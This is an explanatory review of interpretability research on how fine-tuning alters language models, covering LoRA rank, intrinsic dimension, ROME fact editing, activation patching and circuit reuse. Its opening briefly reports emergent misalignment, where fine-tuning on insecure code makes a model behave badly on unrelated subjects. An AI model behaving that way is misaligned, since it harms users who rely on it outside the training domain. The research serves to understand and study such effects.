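# Fine-tuning as a small change to mechanisms a language model already has

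## What are a low-rank update, a circuit and a direction?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network starts with random weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This produces the pretrained model, or base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a much smaller dataset that shows the task or behavior they want, such as turning questions into database queries or refusing to help with weapons.

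Many of the studies that looked at what fine-tuning does inside the network between about 2020 and 2024 came to a similar view. They found that it mostly strengthens, redirects or bypasses mechanisms that pretraining had already built, often through a change to the weights that is small in some sense. This view drew new interest in 2025, when researchers found that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Whether the earlier findings gave reason to expect this depends largely on what "small" and "already built" mean, and researchers use both terms loosely.

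### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta), and processes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most later work uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this description, each token position has a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. A layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, computes something from that input, and adds the result to the stream. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds the opposite. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

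Because the stream is a sum of vectors, it makes sense to ask how much of a particular vector it contains at a given moment. Researchers call that vector a direction when its strength tracks a concept or behaviour, such as caution or rudeness. The idea that concepts generally take this form has a lot of support, but it is still an assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists it among the field's core hypotheses.

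Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of many heads that run in parallel, and each head copies information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. One set of weights determines which token a head copies from, and another determines what it copies. Heads in different layers can work in sequence. For example, to continue a text that begins "The apple is in Box F" and ends "Box F contains the", a model has to find the apple. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced this computation in Llama-7B to four groups of heads. Three groups pass along the position of the right box, and the last uses that position to fetch the object. A circuit is a set of components, like these heads, that together carry out one identifiable computation.

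The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token position alone. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading it as a large collection of pairs:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each key $k_i$ detects a pattern. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the incoming vector $x$ matches the pattern, and the function $\sigma$ cuts off weak or negative matches. Each value $v_i$ is a vector that the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the match. To test this interpretation, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the pieces of training text that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text ending in a time range, and another responded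 to passages about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word a value promoted most matched the word that followed its key's strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases, which is thousands of times better than chance but still a small minority. A typical input also activates hundreds of pairs at once, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from every individual value's. So researchers can reasonably find that a particular value makes the model swear, but the layer's output is nearly always a blend of many values.

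### The weight update and its rank

If a weight matrix is $W$ before fine-tuning and $W'$ after, the weight update is $\Delta W = W' - W$. In full fine-tuning, every entry may change. The rank of the update is the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output. An update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have rank up to 4,096. If the update has rank two, every change it makes to the output, for any input, is a weighted sum of the same two vectors.

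Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, built a training method around this number. Low-rank adaptation freezes $W$ and learns only an added product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a $d$ by $k$ matrix, $B$ has size $d$ by $r$ and $A$ has size $r$ by $k$, so their product has rank at most $r$. $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. In practice, a constant $\alpha/r$ scales the product.

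Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can change all 16,777,216 of its numbers. LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers at rank 8, and 8,192 at rank one. Using LoRA, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that stores a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They designed the method on the hunch that fine-tuning only needs an update of low "intrinsic rank" anyway, which has to be tested by measurement.

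The rank-one case is worth working through, because it is the easiest to interpret and several later experiments rely on it. With $r = 1$, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$. The layer's new output is

$$h' = Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The product $a \cdot x$ is a single number that measures how much of $a$ the input contains, and the layer adds $b$ multiplied by that number. So $a$ determines when the update acts and $b$ determines what it adds. Suppose $a = (0, 1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 0, 2)$. The input $(5, 3, 1)$ gives $a \cdot x = 3$, so the output gains $(0, 0, 6)$. The input $(5, 0, 1)$ gives $a \cdot x = 0$, so the output doesn't change. The input $(5, -3, 1)$ gives $a \cdot x = -3$, so the output gains $(0, 0, -6)$, which points the opposite way from $b$.

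This looks a lot like one key and one value from an MLP layer, except that there is no $\sigma$ and therefore no cutoff. Any input with even a slight component along $a$ gets a little of $b$ added to its output. In thousands of dimensions, hardly any real activation is exactly perpendicular to $a$, so a rank-one update changes the output for nearly every input, though by much more for some than for others.

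How faint depends on the choice of $a$, and Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, showed how far a careful choice can go. Their method, ROME, computes a rank-one update directly, without ordinary fine-tuning, in order to insert a single fact, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. First they recorded the vector $k_*$ that reaches one MLP matrix when the model processes the words "Space Needle", averaged over many random lead-ins. Next they searched for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris". Then they set

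$$a = C^{-1}k_*, \qquad b = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{a \cdot k_*}$$

where $C$ records which vectors commonly reach this matrix in Wikipedia text. Put $k_*$ in and the denominator cancels, so the new output is exactly $v_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ turns $a$ away from whatever the Space Needle has in common with other subjects, which keeps $a \cdot x$ small for them. On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. A rank-one update, then, can be very narrow in its effect if someone designs it to be. Ordinary training has no term in its objective that asks for this.

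### Four meanings of "small"

When a paper reports that fine-tuning is a small change, it may mean any of these:

- The update is small in size: the weights move only a short distance from where they were.
- The update is low in rank.
- Few trainable values suffice to reach good performance.
- The change in activations lies along one direction: on every input, fine-tuning adds more or less of the same vector.

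It is tempting to slide from one to the next, and none of the steps is valid.

An update can be tiny and still have the highest possible rank. Adding 0.001 to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix hardly changes it, but the rank of that update is 4,096. Real training can produce updates of this sort. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) describes full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on a large body of code. In the matrix the paper examines most closely, rebuilding 90% of the update takes roughly 2,000 of the 4,096 possible directions, and adding faint random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar profile. The task itself may need far fewer directions than the update contains, as the paper acknowledges.

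Low rank also does not make an update small. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the main axes of weight matrices before and after training. LoRA often introduced new axes, called intruder dimensions, that had a lot of weight on them and almost no resemblance to any axis of the pretrained matrix. Full fine-tuning made modest adjustments to the old axes and almost never put an intruder dimension among the ten strongest.

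Nor does low rank mean few trainable values. A model has many matrices, and LoRA typically attaches an update to each of them. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that the smallest standard setting, rank one, still trains about three million numbers in Llama-3-8B. (Changing few weights does not give low rank either. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning left at least 68.5% of the weights effectively untouched, while the updates they measured had over 99% of the maximum rank.)

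Morris and colleagues then trained far fewer parameters, only 13. They froze the main axes of each weight matrix and used the 13 numbers to scale fixed recombinations of those axes, sharing the same numbers across matrices throughout the model. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. The 13 numbers are not a single direction, because each matrix has its own axes and so turns them into a different change at a different point in the computation. The experiment shows how little information the training had to supply, but not what the change in activations looks like.

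A fine-tuning update can also act mostly along a single direction when its rank allows many more. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 LoRA updates, which can write to 64 directions, on single layers of Google's Gemma 3 12B. One of their datasets consisted of choices between a risky and a safe option. Another gave distances from an unnamed city, which the model had to identify. They recorded the vector that each update added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and compared the vectors in pairs. Nearly all lay along the same line. Adding a fixed vector along that line to the original model reproduced much of the fine-tuned behaviour, though less reliably.

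Of the four claims, the one about activations probably matters most for how widely the effects of fine-tuning spread, because a vector that the model adds on nearly every input will affect nearly every input. A small norm or a small number of trainable values doesn't imply such a broad effect.

### What makes a mechanism "existing"

The phrase "existing mechanism" is also loose. Applied strictly to a circuit, it means that the same components produce the behaviour in the base and fine-tuned models, and that each component does the same job in both. Prakash and colleagues tested both claims. In its weaker sense, the phrase covers a direction that the base model already represents and that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens. Wang and colleagues mean something like this when they suggest that training finds a representation which the model's circuits already use. They call this a "fuzzy hypothesis",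 and one of their own results seems to conflict with it. On a task about mathematical functions, training the vector again from a different random start gave a vector with low similarity to the first. If training were finding a single existing direction, the two vectors should have been more similar.

Researchers have four main ways to check such claims, and the evidence they give differs in strength.

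Ablation means removing a component to see what the model can no longer do. The crude form sets the component's output to zero. Since zero has no special meaning inside a network, many researchers substitute the component's average output over a dataset. To test a whole circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If a circuit found in the base model still produces most of the behaviour in the fine-tuned model when everything else is ablated, that is good evidence that fine-tuning reused it.

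Activation patching is more precise because it swaps activations instead of deleting them. In the worked example of *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second prompt with the activation at one layer and one position replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information about which landmark it was. Repeating this over all layers and positions gives a map of where the model carries that information. The method also works between models. When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from fine-tuned models into the base model, the base model did better on the box task, which would be very unlikely if the two encoded the information in unrelated ways.

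Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the direction of the swap changes what one learns. Copying activations from a working run into a broken one shows which of them suffice to restore the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one shows which are necessary. The results can differ a lot. If a component needs two inputs at once, restoring either alone achieves nothing, but damaging either breaks the behaviour. If two components can each do the job, damaging one may have very little effect. Transformers contain backup heads that become active after a researcher disables the usual ones, and in one study they made up for about 70% of the loss, so a component can look much less important than it is. Every patching result holds only for the kind of prompt used to obtain it.

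Probing addresses an easier question, which is whether a model's activations contain information about some property. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict the property from the activations. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, for example, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on GPT-2 medium that told toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, not that the model uses it. A probe on its own is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism, since it can pick up properties that are useless for the model's own task, and a flexible enough probe can memorise its training labels.

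Steering provides some of the missing causal evidence. Researchers add a direction to the residual stream, or subtract it, while the model generates text. When Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe's direction at the last layer, the average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.453 to 0.245, with only a slight loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. So the direction affects behaviour. But the model may usually produce toxic text through a different mechanism, and seldom use this one without intervention. The more convincing studies therefore combine methods.

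A low-rank update to a trained model can have narrow or broad effects. ROME's rank-one update changes what a model answers about one landmark and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. The updates that Wang and colleagues trained added vectors along the same line whether the model was reading its training data or an account of a sea battle. These examples leave open whether fine-tuning on narrow data, if it adjusts what is already there, changes the model narrowly or broadly.

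## How small is the weight change that fine-tuning makes?

The belief that fine-tuning is a small change comes largely from a measurement made in 2020. People were then successfully fine-tuning language models with hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand labelled examples. Ordinary training of so many weights on so little data should have overfitted badly. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed that a pretrained model can learn a typical task with very few free parameters, and tried to measure how many it needs.

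### Fine-tuning with 207 numbers

Put all $D$ weights of a model into one long vector, and call its pretrained value $\theta_0$. Instead of training this vector directly, train a much shorter one, $\theta^d$, which has only $d$ numbers, and set

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta^d)$$

Here $P$ is a linear map that the researchers choose at random and then freeze. Each of the $d$ numbers scales a fixed random pattern across the whole model, so increasing one number changes every weight, raising some and lowering others. When all $d$ numbers are zero, the model is the pretrained one. Training can move the weights only within this random $d$-dimensional slice of all possible settings.

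Storing $P$ as an ordinary table would take 1.42 terabytes for $d = 1{,}000$ and a model the size of RoBERTa-Large, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random map that a computer can regenerate from a seed. In the version used for their main figures, a few of the $d$ numbers scale the change in each layer up or down.

They repeated the training for many values of $d$ to find the smallest one that reached 90% of full fine-tuning's score. This value is the task's intrinsic dimension. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the threshold is 76.5%. That is fairly low for a yes-or-no task where guessing gets half the answers right, because 76.5% is only about three quarters of the way from guessing to the full result.

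The table gives the estimates for two tasks and four models. BERT and RoBERTa are early language models that learned by filling in missing words. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences paraphrase each other, and there are about 3,700 training pairs. QQP is the same task with pairs of questions, and it has about 363,000 training pairs.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
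| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so 207 numbers is less than one for every million weights. These counts are upper bounds, because a well-chosen slice might need fewer dimensions than a random one.

Larger models needed fewer numbers. The trend held on MRPC across a wider set of models, although those models also differed in how they were pretrained. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured six tasks after every 10,000 updates, up to 200,000. The intrinsic dimension kept falling, even though the pretraining objective includes none of these tasks. It stayed higher for hard tasks than for easy ones such as judging whether a review is positive.

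Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this as compression. Someone who already has the pretrained RoBERTa-Large needs only a random seed and about 200 numbers, less than a kilobyte, to reconstruct a model that does MRPC tolerably well. On this view, pretraining builds a framework in which language tasks have short descriptions, and fine-tuning supplies the description. They also derive a bound on how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. The bound grows with $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, so a model for a task with a short description should generalise better. It covers only models trained inside such a slice. They say that nobody had yet shown that ordinary training stays in one, though they thought the experiments suggested that it does.

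The 207-dimension result shows that adequate solutions are extremely plentiful around a pretrained model, but it is much weaker evidence about which of them ordinary training reaches or what mechanism that solution uses. In three-dimensional space, a random line through a point will nearly always miss another given line, while a random plane through the point will usually hit it. More generally, a random $d$-dimensional slice of a $D$-dimensional space can be expected to meet a set of good solutions only if that set has roughly $D - d$ dimensions or more. If 207 dimensions are enough, then good solutions must extend in all but about 207 of the 355 million dimensions.

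A small intrinsic dimension also doesn't imply a low-rank update. If $d = 1$, the single trainable number multiplies a fixed random pattern. The part of that pattern that falls on a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix is itself a random matrix, which almost certainly has full rank, so one trainable value can produce an update of rank 1,024. Hu and colleagues name the intrinsic dimension result as an inspiration for LoRA, but they hypothesized low rank by analogy and had to test it separately.

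### Rank one on GPT-3

Their main test used GPT-3, which has 96 layers and 175 billion weights. They applied LoRA updates to two matrices in each attention layer: the query matrix, which helps determine which positions a head attends to, and the value matrix, which helps determine what it copies from them. The two tasks were WikiSQL, in which the model writes a database query that answers a question, and MultiNLI, in which it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

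The rank of the weight change made almost no difference to accuracy. On WikiSQL, accuracy was 73.4% at rank one, 73.5% at rank 64 and 73.8% with full fine-tuning, and repeated runs varied by about half a point. On MultiNLI, it was 91.3% at rank one, 91.4% at rank 64 and 89.5% with full fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MultiNLI with six worked examples in its prompt, which is not far above chance, so rank-one changes to the attention matrices made a very large difference to its behaviour.

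The result depends somewhat on which weights are updated. When only the query matrix was updated, WikiSQL accuracy rose from 68.8% at rank one to 70.5% at rank four, but it never reached the accuracy achieved by updating more matrices. When the much smaller GPT-2 Medium was fine-tuned to write restaurant descriptions, its loss on held-out text improved up to rank 16 and then stayed flat, even at ranks in the hundreds.

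If a task needs only a few directions, separate training runs should find the same ones. Hu and colleagues compared a rank-8 update with a rank-64 update, using a score that runs from 0 for no shared directions to 1 for complete overlap. The strongest direction in each overlapped with a score above 0.5, and the others hardly overlapped at all. Two rank-64 runs with different random starts also shared several of their strongest directions, whereas two random matrices shared none. Hu and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining directions were noise accumulated during training, which seems a fair reading.

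### Does the update amplify what was already there?

Hu and colleagues then compared the update with the pretrained weights, and this comparison bears most directly on whether fine-tuning reuses what a model already has. A singular value decomposition breaks $\Delta W$ into pairs of directions. Each pair has an input direction (a column of $V$), an output direction (a column of $U$) and a strength, called a singular value. One can then ask how strongly the pretrained matrix $W$ already carries those inputs to those outputs, by computing

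$$\lVert U^\top W V \rVert_F$$

The subscript denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which serves as a measure of overall size.

Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 LoRA update with the pretrained query matrix $W$ in layer 48. The update had norm 6.91, and $W$ had norm 61.95. When they projected $W$ onto the update's directions, the result had norm 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the four strongest directions of $W$ itself. They concluded that the update amplifies features that $W$ already has, since 0.32 is well above 0.02, but doesn't emphasise, since 0.32 is far below 21.67. The amplification factor is large, at about 21.5 (6.91 divided by 0.32). They suggest that LoRA strengthens features "that were learned but not emphasized in the general pre-training model".

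The first conclusion partly holds. An overlap 16 times above chance is unlikely to be a coincidence, but 0.32 is only about half a percent of the norm of $W$.

The amplification factor is much weaker evidence, because it gets larger as the overlap gets smaller. An update of the same size that points in four random directions would have a factor of 6.91 divided by 0.02, or about 345, but nobody would say that it amplifies existing features 345-fold. At rank 64 the measured factor falls to about 1.9, while a random update would have a factor of about 11. A factor of 21.5 is what one would see if the direction was almost absent from $W$ and training added it.

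The sizes also suggest that the update did more than amplify what the pretrained matrix $W$ already did. If the update's norm of 6.91 is spread evenly over four directions, each has a strength of about 3.5. $W$ is 12,288 numbers wide and has a norm of 61.95, so its typical singular value is about $61.95/\sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 0.56$. The update's directions are therefore roughly six times stronger than a typical direction of $W$, and they lie where $W$ had almost no effect.

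This does not show that the feature was new to the model, because the calculation covers only one matrix. Earlier layers may already compute the concept behind the input direction, and the rest of the attention head may already use the output direction, even if this matrix hardly connected the two. In that case, fine-tuning would have added a new connection between existing parts. Only experiments on activations, not comparisons of weights, can distinguish this from a wholly new mechanism.

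Hu and colleagues did not expect a low rank to work for every task. In a footnote, they write that if a task were in a different language from the one used in pretraining, retraining the entire model could certainly outperform LoRA with a small rank. By their account, whether a low rank is enough depends on how much of the task pretraining has already covered.

### What full fine-tuning does when nothing limits its rank

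A LoRA experiment can show that a low-rank update is enough, but not that ordinary training would produce one, because LoRA only allows low-rank updates. To find out, researchers have to run full fine-tuning and measure the rank of the weight change.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* counted how many directions it takes to rebuild 90% of the weight update in Llama-2-7B. After the first 250 million tokens of Python code, the count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA setup. It grew with further training and was higher in MLP layers than in attention layers.

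The extra rank improved performance more on some datasets than on others. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and the best LoRA model, at rank 256, solved 22.4%. Full fine-tuning was already close to 22.4% after 4 billion tokens. On a much smaller dataset of programming questions with answers, LoRA solved 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, which matched full fine-tuning. On mathematics questions, rank 64 came within two points of full fine-tuning. The paper suggests this is because mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining text than code is. On a general mixture of instructions and conversations, fairly low ranks were enough. These results fit the footnote about a new language fairly well, since tasks further from what pretraining covered seem to need more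 rank.

The direct measurement of rank covered only training on billions of tokens of raw code, and the paper notes that fine-tuning on instructions might give lower ranks. Shuttleworth and colleagues partly filled this gap by fully fine-tuning RoBERTa-Base on MultiNLI, an ordinary classification task. They computed the effective rank of the update, a measure that gives strong directions more weight than weak ones. It was consistently above 400, out of a possible 768.

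The intrinsic dimension study also included RoBERTa-Base, and 896 numbers were enough for 90% of the full score on two similar tasks. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' runs, rank-one LoRA finished less than a point behind full fine-tuning on MultiNLI. So a few hundred numbers or a rank-one update can be enough for this model on this sort of task, but unconstrained training still spreads its change over hundreds of directions. The change is also spread widely in a more recent model, Llama-3.2-3B, whose residual stream has 3,072 dimensions. *BoHA* (2025) reports an effective rank of about 2,130 for a full fine-tuning update of that model.

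### How much of that rank does any work?

Real fine-tuning updates are considerably more concentrated than random noise, although the profile of the Llama-2-7B update resembled that of noise closely enough to suggest that most of its directions might be noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the two using the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix divided by the square of its largest singular value. The stable rank is close to one if one direction dominates and equals the full rank if all directions are equally strong. As a share of the maximum, a supervised fine-tuning update scored 0.080 and random noise scored 0.336.

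In the same paper, the difference between two unrelated models scored 0.077, almost the same as the actual fine-tuning update. A low score therefore doesn't show that a weight change came from fine-tuning, and a rank reported without a baseline is weak evidence for or against the low-rank picture.

Studies that compare $W$ before and after training call for similar caution. *GRRR* (2026) examined 29 cases in which developers had trained a language model further, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning. The singular values of the weight matrices barely changed, even where the matrices had moved a lot. However, Weyl's inequality implies that no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of the update. If the update is small, the large singular values of $W$ must stay close to their original values, whatever the training did. The result therefore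 does not by itself show that training changes which directions a matrix uses far more than how strongly it uses them, which would count against "amplification" as a general description. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* recommends comparing such results with those from a random update of equal size.

A toy model allows cleaner experiments. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small transformers only on invented facts. The models had 31 million weights and matrices of rank up to 256, and the simplest dataset had 120,000 subjects with six attributes each. They used full fine-tuning to change some of the facts and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the update. Changing a single fact took fewer than 40 directions, especially in the MLP layers. Changing ten facts took far more, and so did replacing one attribute with the same value for every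 subject.

Yet these counts were a poor guide to the rank the edits required. LoRA at rank 32 could make ten identical changes, and rank 64 was enough for ten different ones. When Iofinova and Alistarh let full fine-tuning change only some of the layers, the rank of the update fell, sometimes by a factor of ten, and small edits still worked. They concluded that many weight changes of very different rank lead to much the same result. This also seems the best explanation of the RoBERTa figures. Full fine-tuning arrives at high-rank solutions because nothing keeps the rank low, and there are so many solutions that low-rank ones exist too.

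One of their experiments also shows that training may make a larger change when a small one would have been enough. The model was trained to give every subject the same value for one attribute. It could have left its stored facts alone and learned to output that value whenever a prompt asked for the attribute. But its overall accuracy fell from 95% to between 70% and 80%, so training must have disturbed much more than that.

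### Few directions can still be disruptive

If training has to fit a task into a few directions, each may need to be strong, which may be why Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in LoRA models. Judging from the sizes above, the rank-4 update to GPT-3 probably contained something similar. Intruder dimensions became rarer as the LoRA rank rose, and one Llama-2-7B model trained at rank 2,048 had none among its strongest directions.

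Shuttleworth and colleagues tested what intruder dimensions do by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model that had learned mathematics at rank 256, cutting these dimensions to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's predictions on ordinary text. In RoBERTa models, shrinking neighbouring directions from the pretrained matrix instead made the damage worse. The part of the update least like anything in the pretrained weights therefore caused much of the damage in these models while contributing little to the task.

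LoRA models still usually lost less of their general ability than fully fine-tuned ones, both in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* and in Shuttleworth and colleagues' comparison. They could lose more at high learning rates, or when they learned several tasks in succession and gained new intruder dimensions with each.

*Behemoth* suggests a different kind of side effect. In one version of the data, two attributes always had matching values, so that the first determined the second. Iofinova and Alistarh trained the model to give one fixed answer for the first attribute and never mentioned the second. With LoRA, the second attribute tended to change as well, and more so at lower ranks. With full fine-tuning, it barely changed. This is a single result from a tiny model trained only on invented facts, so finding out whether rank affects the spread of misalignment would take experiments on real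 language models.

### Reinforcement learning changes few weights, in many directions

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement learning makes the model's own high-scoring answers more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates are sparse but nearly full-rank. Across seven algorithms and ten models, 5% to 30% of the weights changed, and these were scattered through nearly every matrix. When the researchers trained only those weights and froze the others, they got the same test accuracy and almost exactly the same final model.

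*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern and contrasts it with supervised fine-tuning, which left only about 5% to 15% of weights unchanged. A figure caption in the paper reverses the supervised number, apparently by mistake. Some of the sparsity may come from rounding, because computers store weights to limited precision and a very small change can disappear. The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance a researcher allows.

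An update can be sparse and still have nearly full rank. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gives an update of full rank, even though it changes only about one weight in 4,000. When 5% or more of the weights change in a scattered pattern, we should expect the update to have full rank.

Rank in this strict sense counts every direction, however faint, so it doesn't measure how many of them matter. *GRRR* found that the stable rank of updates ranged from 6.6 to 382 across its 29 cases, with the highest value in the supervised fine-tuning of a model called MiMo. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced a large gain in mathematics by training only 13 parameters. The high strict rank of ordinary fine-tuning updates probably reflects how training scatters small changes more than what the task requires.

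### Which senses of "small" hold?

Of the four senses of "small", "few trainable values" has the best support. It holds for supervised fine-tuning on tasks close to the pretraining data, and for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in at least one capable model. It has little support on harder material, such as large amounts of code, where even LoRA at rank 256 fell behind full fine-tuning.

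The claim that fine-tuning makes a low-rank change to the weights holds only in a weaker form. For tasks close to pretraining, some low-rank updates work well, and LoRA finds them. Full fine-tuning mostly doesn't produce low-rank updates, even on simple classification. The one clear exception here is a change to a single fact in a toy model. People who say that fine-tuning "is" low-rank have usually measured LoRA, where the experimenter chose the rank.

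The size of the weight change depends on how long a model trains and what it trains on. The rank-4 update to GPT-3's query matrix had about 11% of the norm of the matrix, which is modest but not negligible. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* counts the mathematics and coding versions of the Qwen2.5 models as large departures from their base models. Reinforcement learning makes a change that is small in another sense, since it leaves most individual weights unchanged.

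The remaining sense of "small" is a change in activations along a single direction, which measurements of weights cannot establish. A rank-400 update may push nearly every activation in the same direction, as the rank-64 updates of Wang and colleagues did, and a rank-one update may have almost no effect outside its training data.

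## Do fine-tuned models reuse the circuits they already had?

Measuring the weights can show how much fine-tuning changed a model, but not whether the model still does a task with the same parts. To learn that, researchers find the circuit for the task in both the base model and the fine-tuned model, then compare the two. Prakash and colleagues made the best-known comparison, using the task of tracking objects in boxes.

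### How Llama-7B keeps track of boxes

Each prompt in the full task describes seven boxes with one object in each, so guessing randomly among the objects would be right 14% of the time. The descriptions name the object before the box, but the question names the box first, so a model can't answer by finding an identical stretch of earlier text and copying the next word.

Llama-7B answered 66% of these questions about boxes correctly. Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, got 67%. Two other versions, Goat and FLoat, were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning, and both got 82%. Their improvement is a benign case of spillover, since the arithmetic data didn't involve boxes.

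To find Llama's circuit, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, a finer version of activation patching. For every prompt, they made a scrambled one with different objects, labels and question. They replaced the signal that one attention head sends to another with the signal from the scrambled prompt, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They began with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards. This gave them 90 heads, and dropping those that contributed less than 1% left 72. They kept all the MLP layers, so the circuit describes how the model moves information between tokens but not how it transforms that information.

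The 72 heads form four groups that pass information along in sequence. Five "structure readers" gather information about the correct box's description where its label first appears. Twenty "position detectors" receive this information at the label in the question, and seven "position transmitters" move it to the last token. There, 40 "value fetchers" use it to find the object and copy it to the output.

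The researchers tested whether the heads pass along a position, the label or the object itself. For example, Llama might get a prompt that puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The researchers replace the output of some heads with the same heads' output from another prompt, which puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asks about Box C. The model should now answer "computer" if those heads carry the object, or "cross", the third object in its own prompt, if they carry a position. Tests like this showed that 14 of the 20 position detectors and five of the seven position transmitters carry the position, while all 40 value fetchers carry the object. No test revealed what the structure readers carry, so the team named them for the tokens they attend to.

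### Is a circuit that more than doubled still the same mechanism?

Prakash and colleagues then kept only these 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average. They also searched for the circuit from scratch in Goat and FLoat, and found 175 heads in each. The table gives each model's accuracy with all its heads intact and with only one of the two sets intact.

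| Model | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads only | Goat's 175 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The fine-tuned models do use the original circuit, since random sets of 72 heads scored about zero in every model. The circuit works better in Goat than in Llama, but it accounts for only seven of the 16 points Goat gained over Llama. The other nine depend on heads outside the circuit.

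The paper describes Goat's circuit as roughly a superset of Llama's, but this is loose, because only 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit appear in the same group in Goat's. Five of the missing value fetchers are among Goat's position transmitters instead. Goat's circuit also includes more than a hundred heads that Llama's does not. Taken at face value, these differences mean that fine-tuning did more than strengthen the original circuit.

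Much of that growth is probably an artefact, though. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't give a cutoff, and the team started from 90 heads in Llama but 200 in Goat and FLoat. Llama's circuit was also incomplete. Without its 40 value fetchers, the isolated circuit got nothing right, while the full model without them still got 19%, so heads outside the circuit must have been able to partly replace them.

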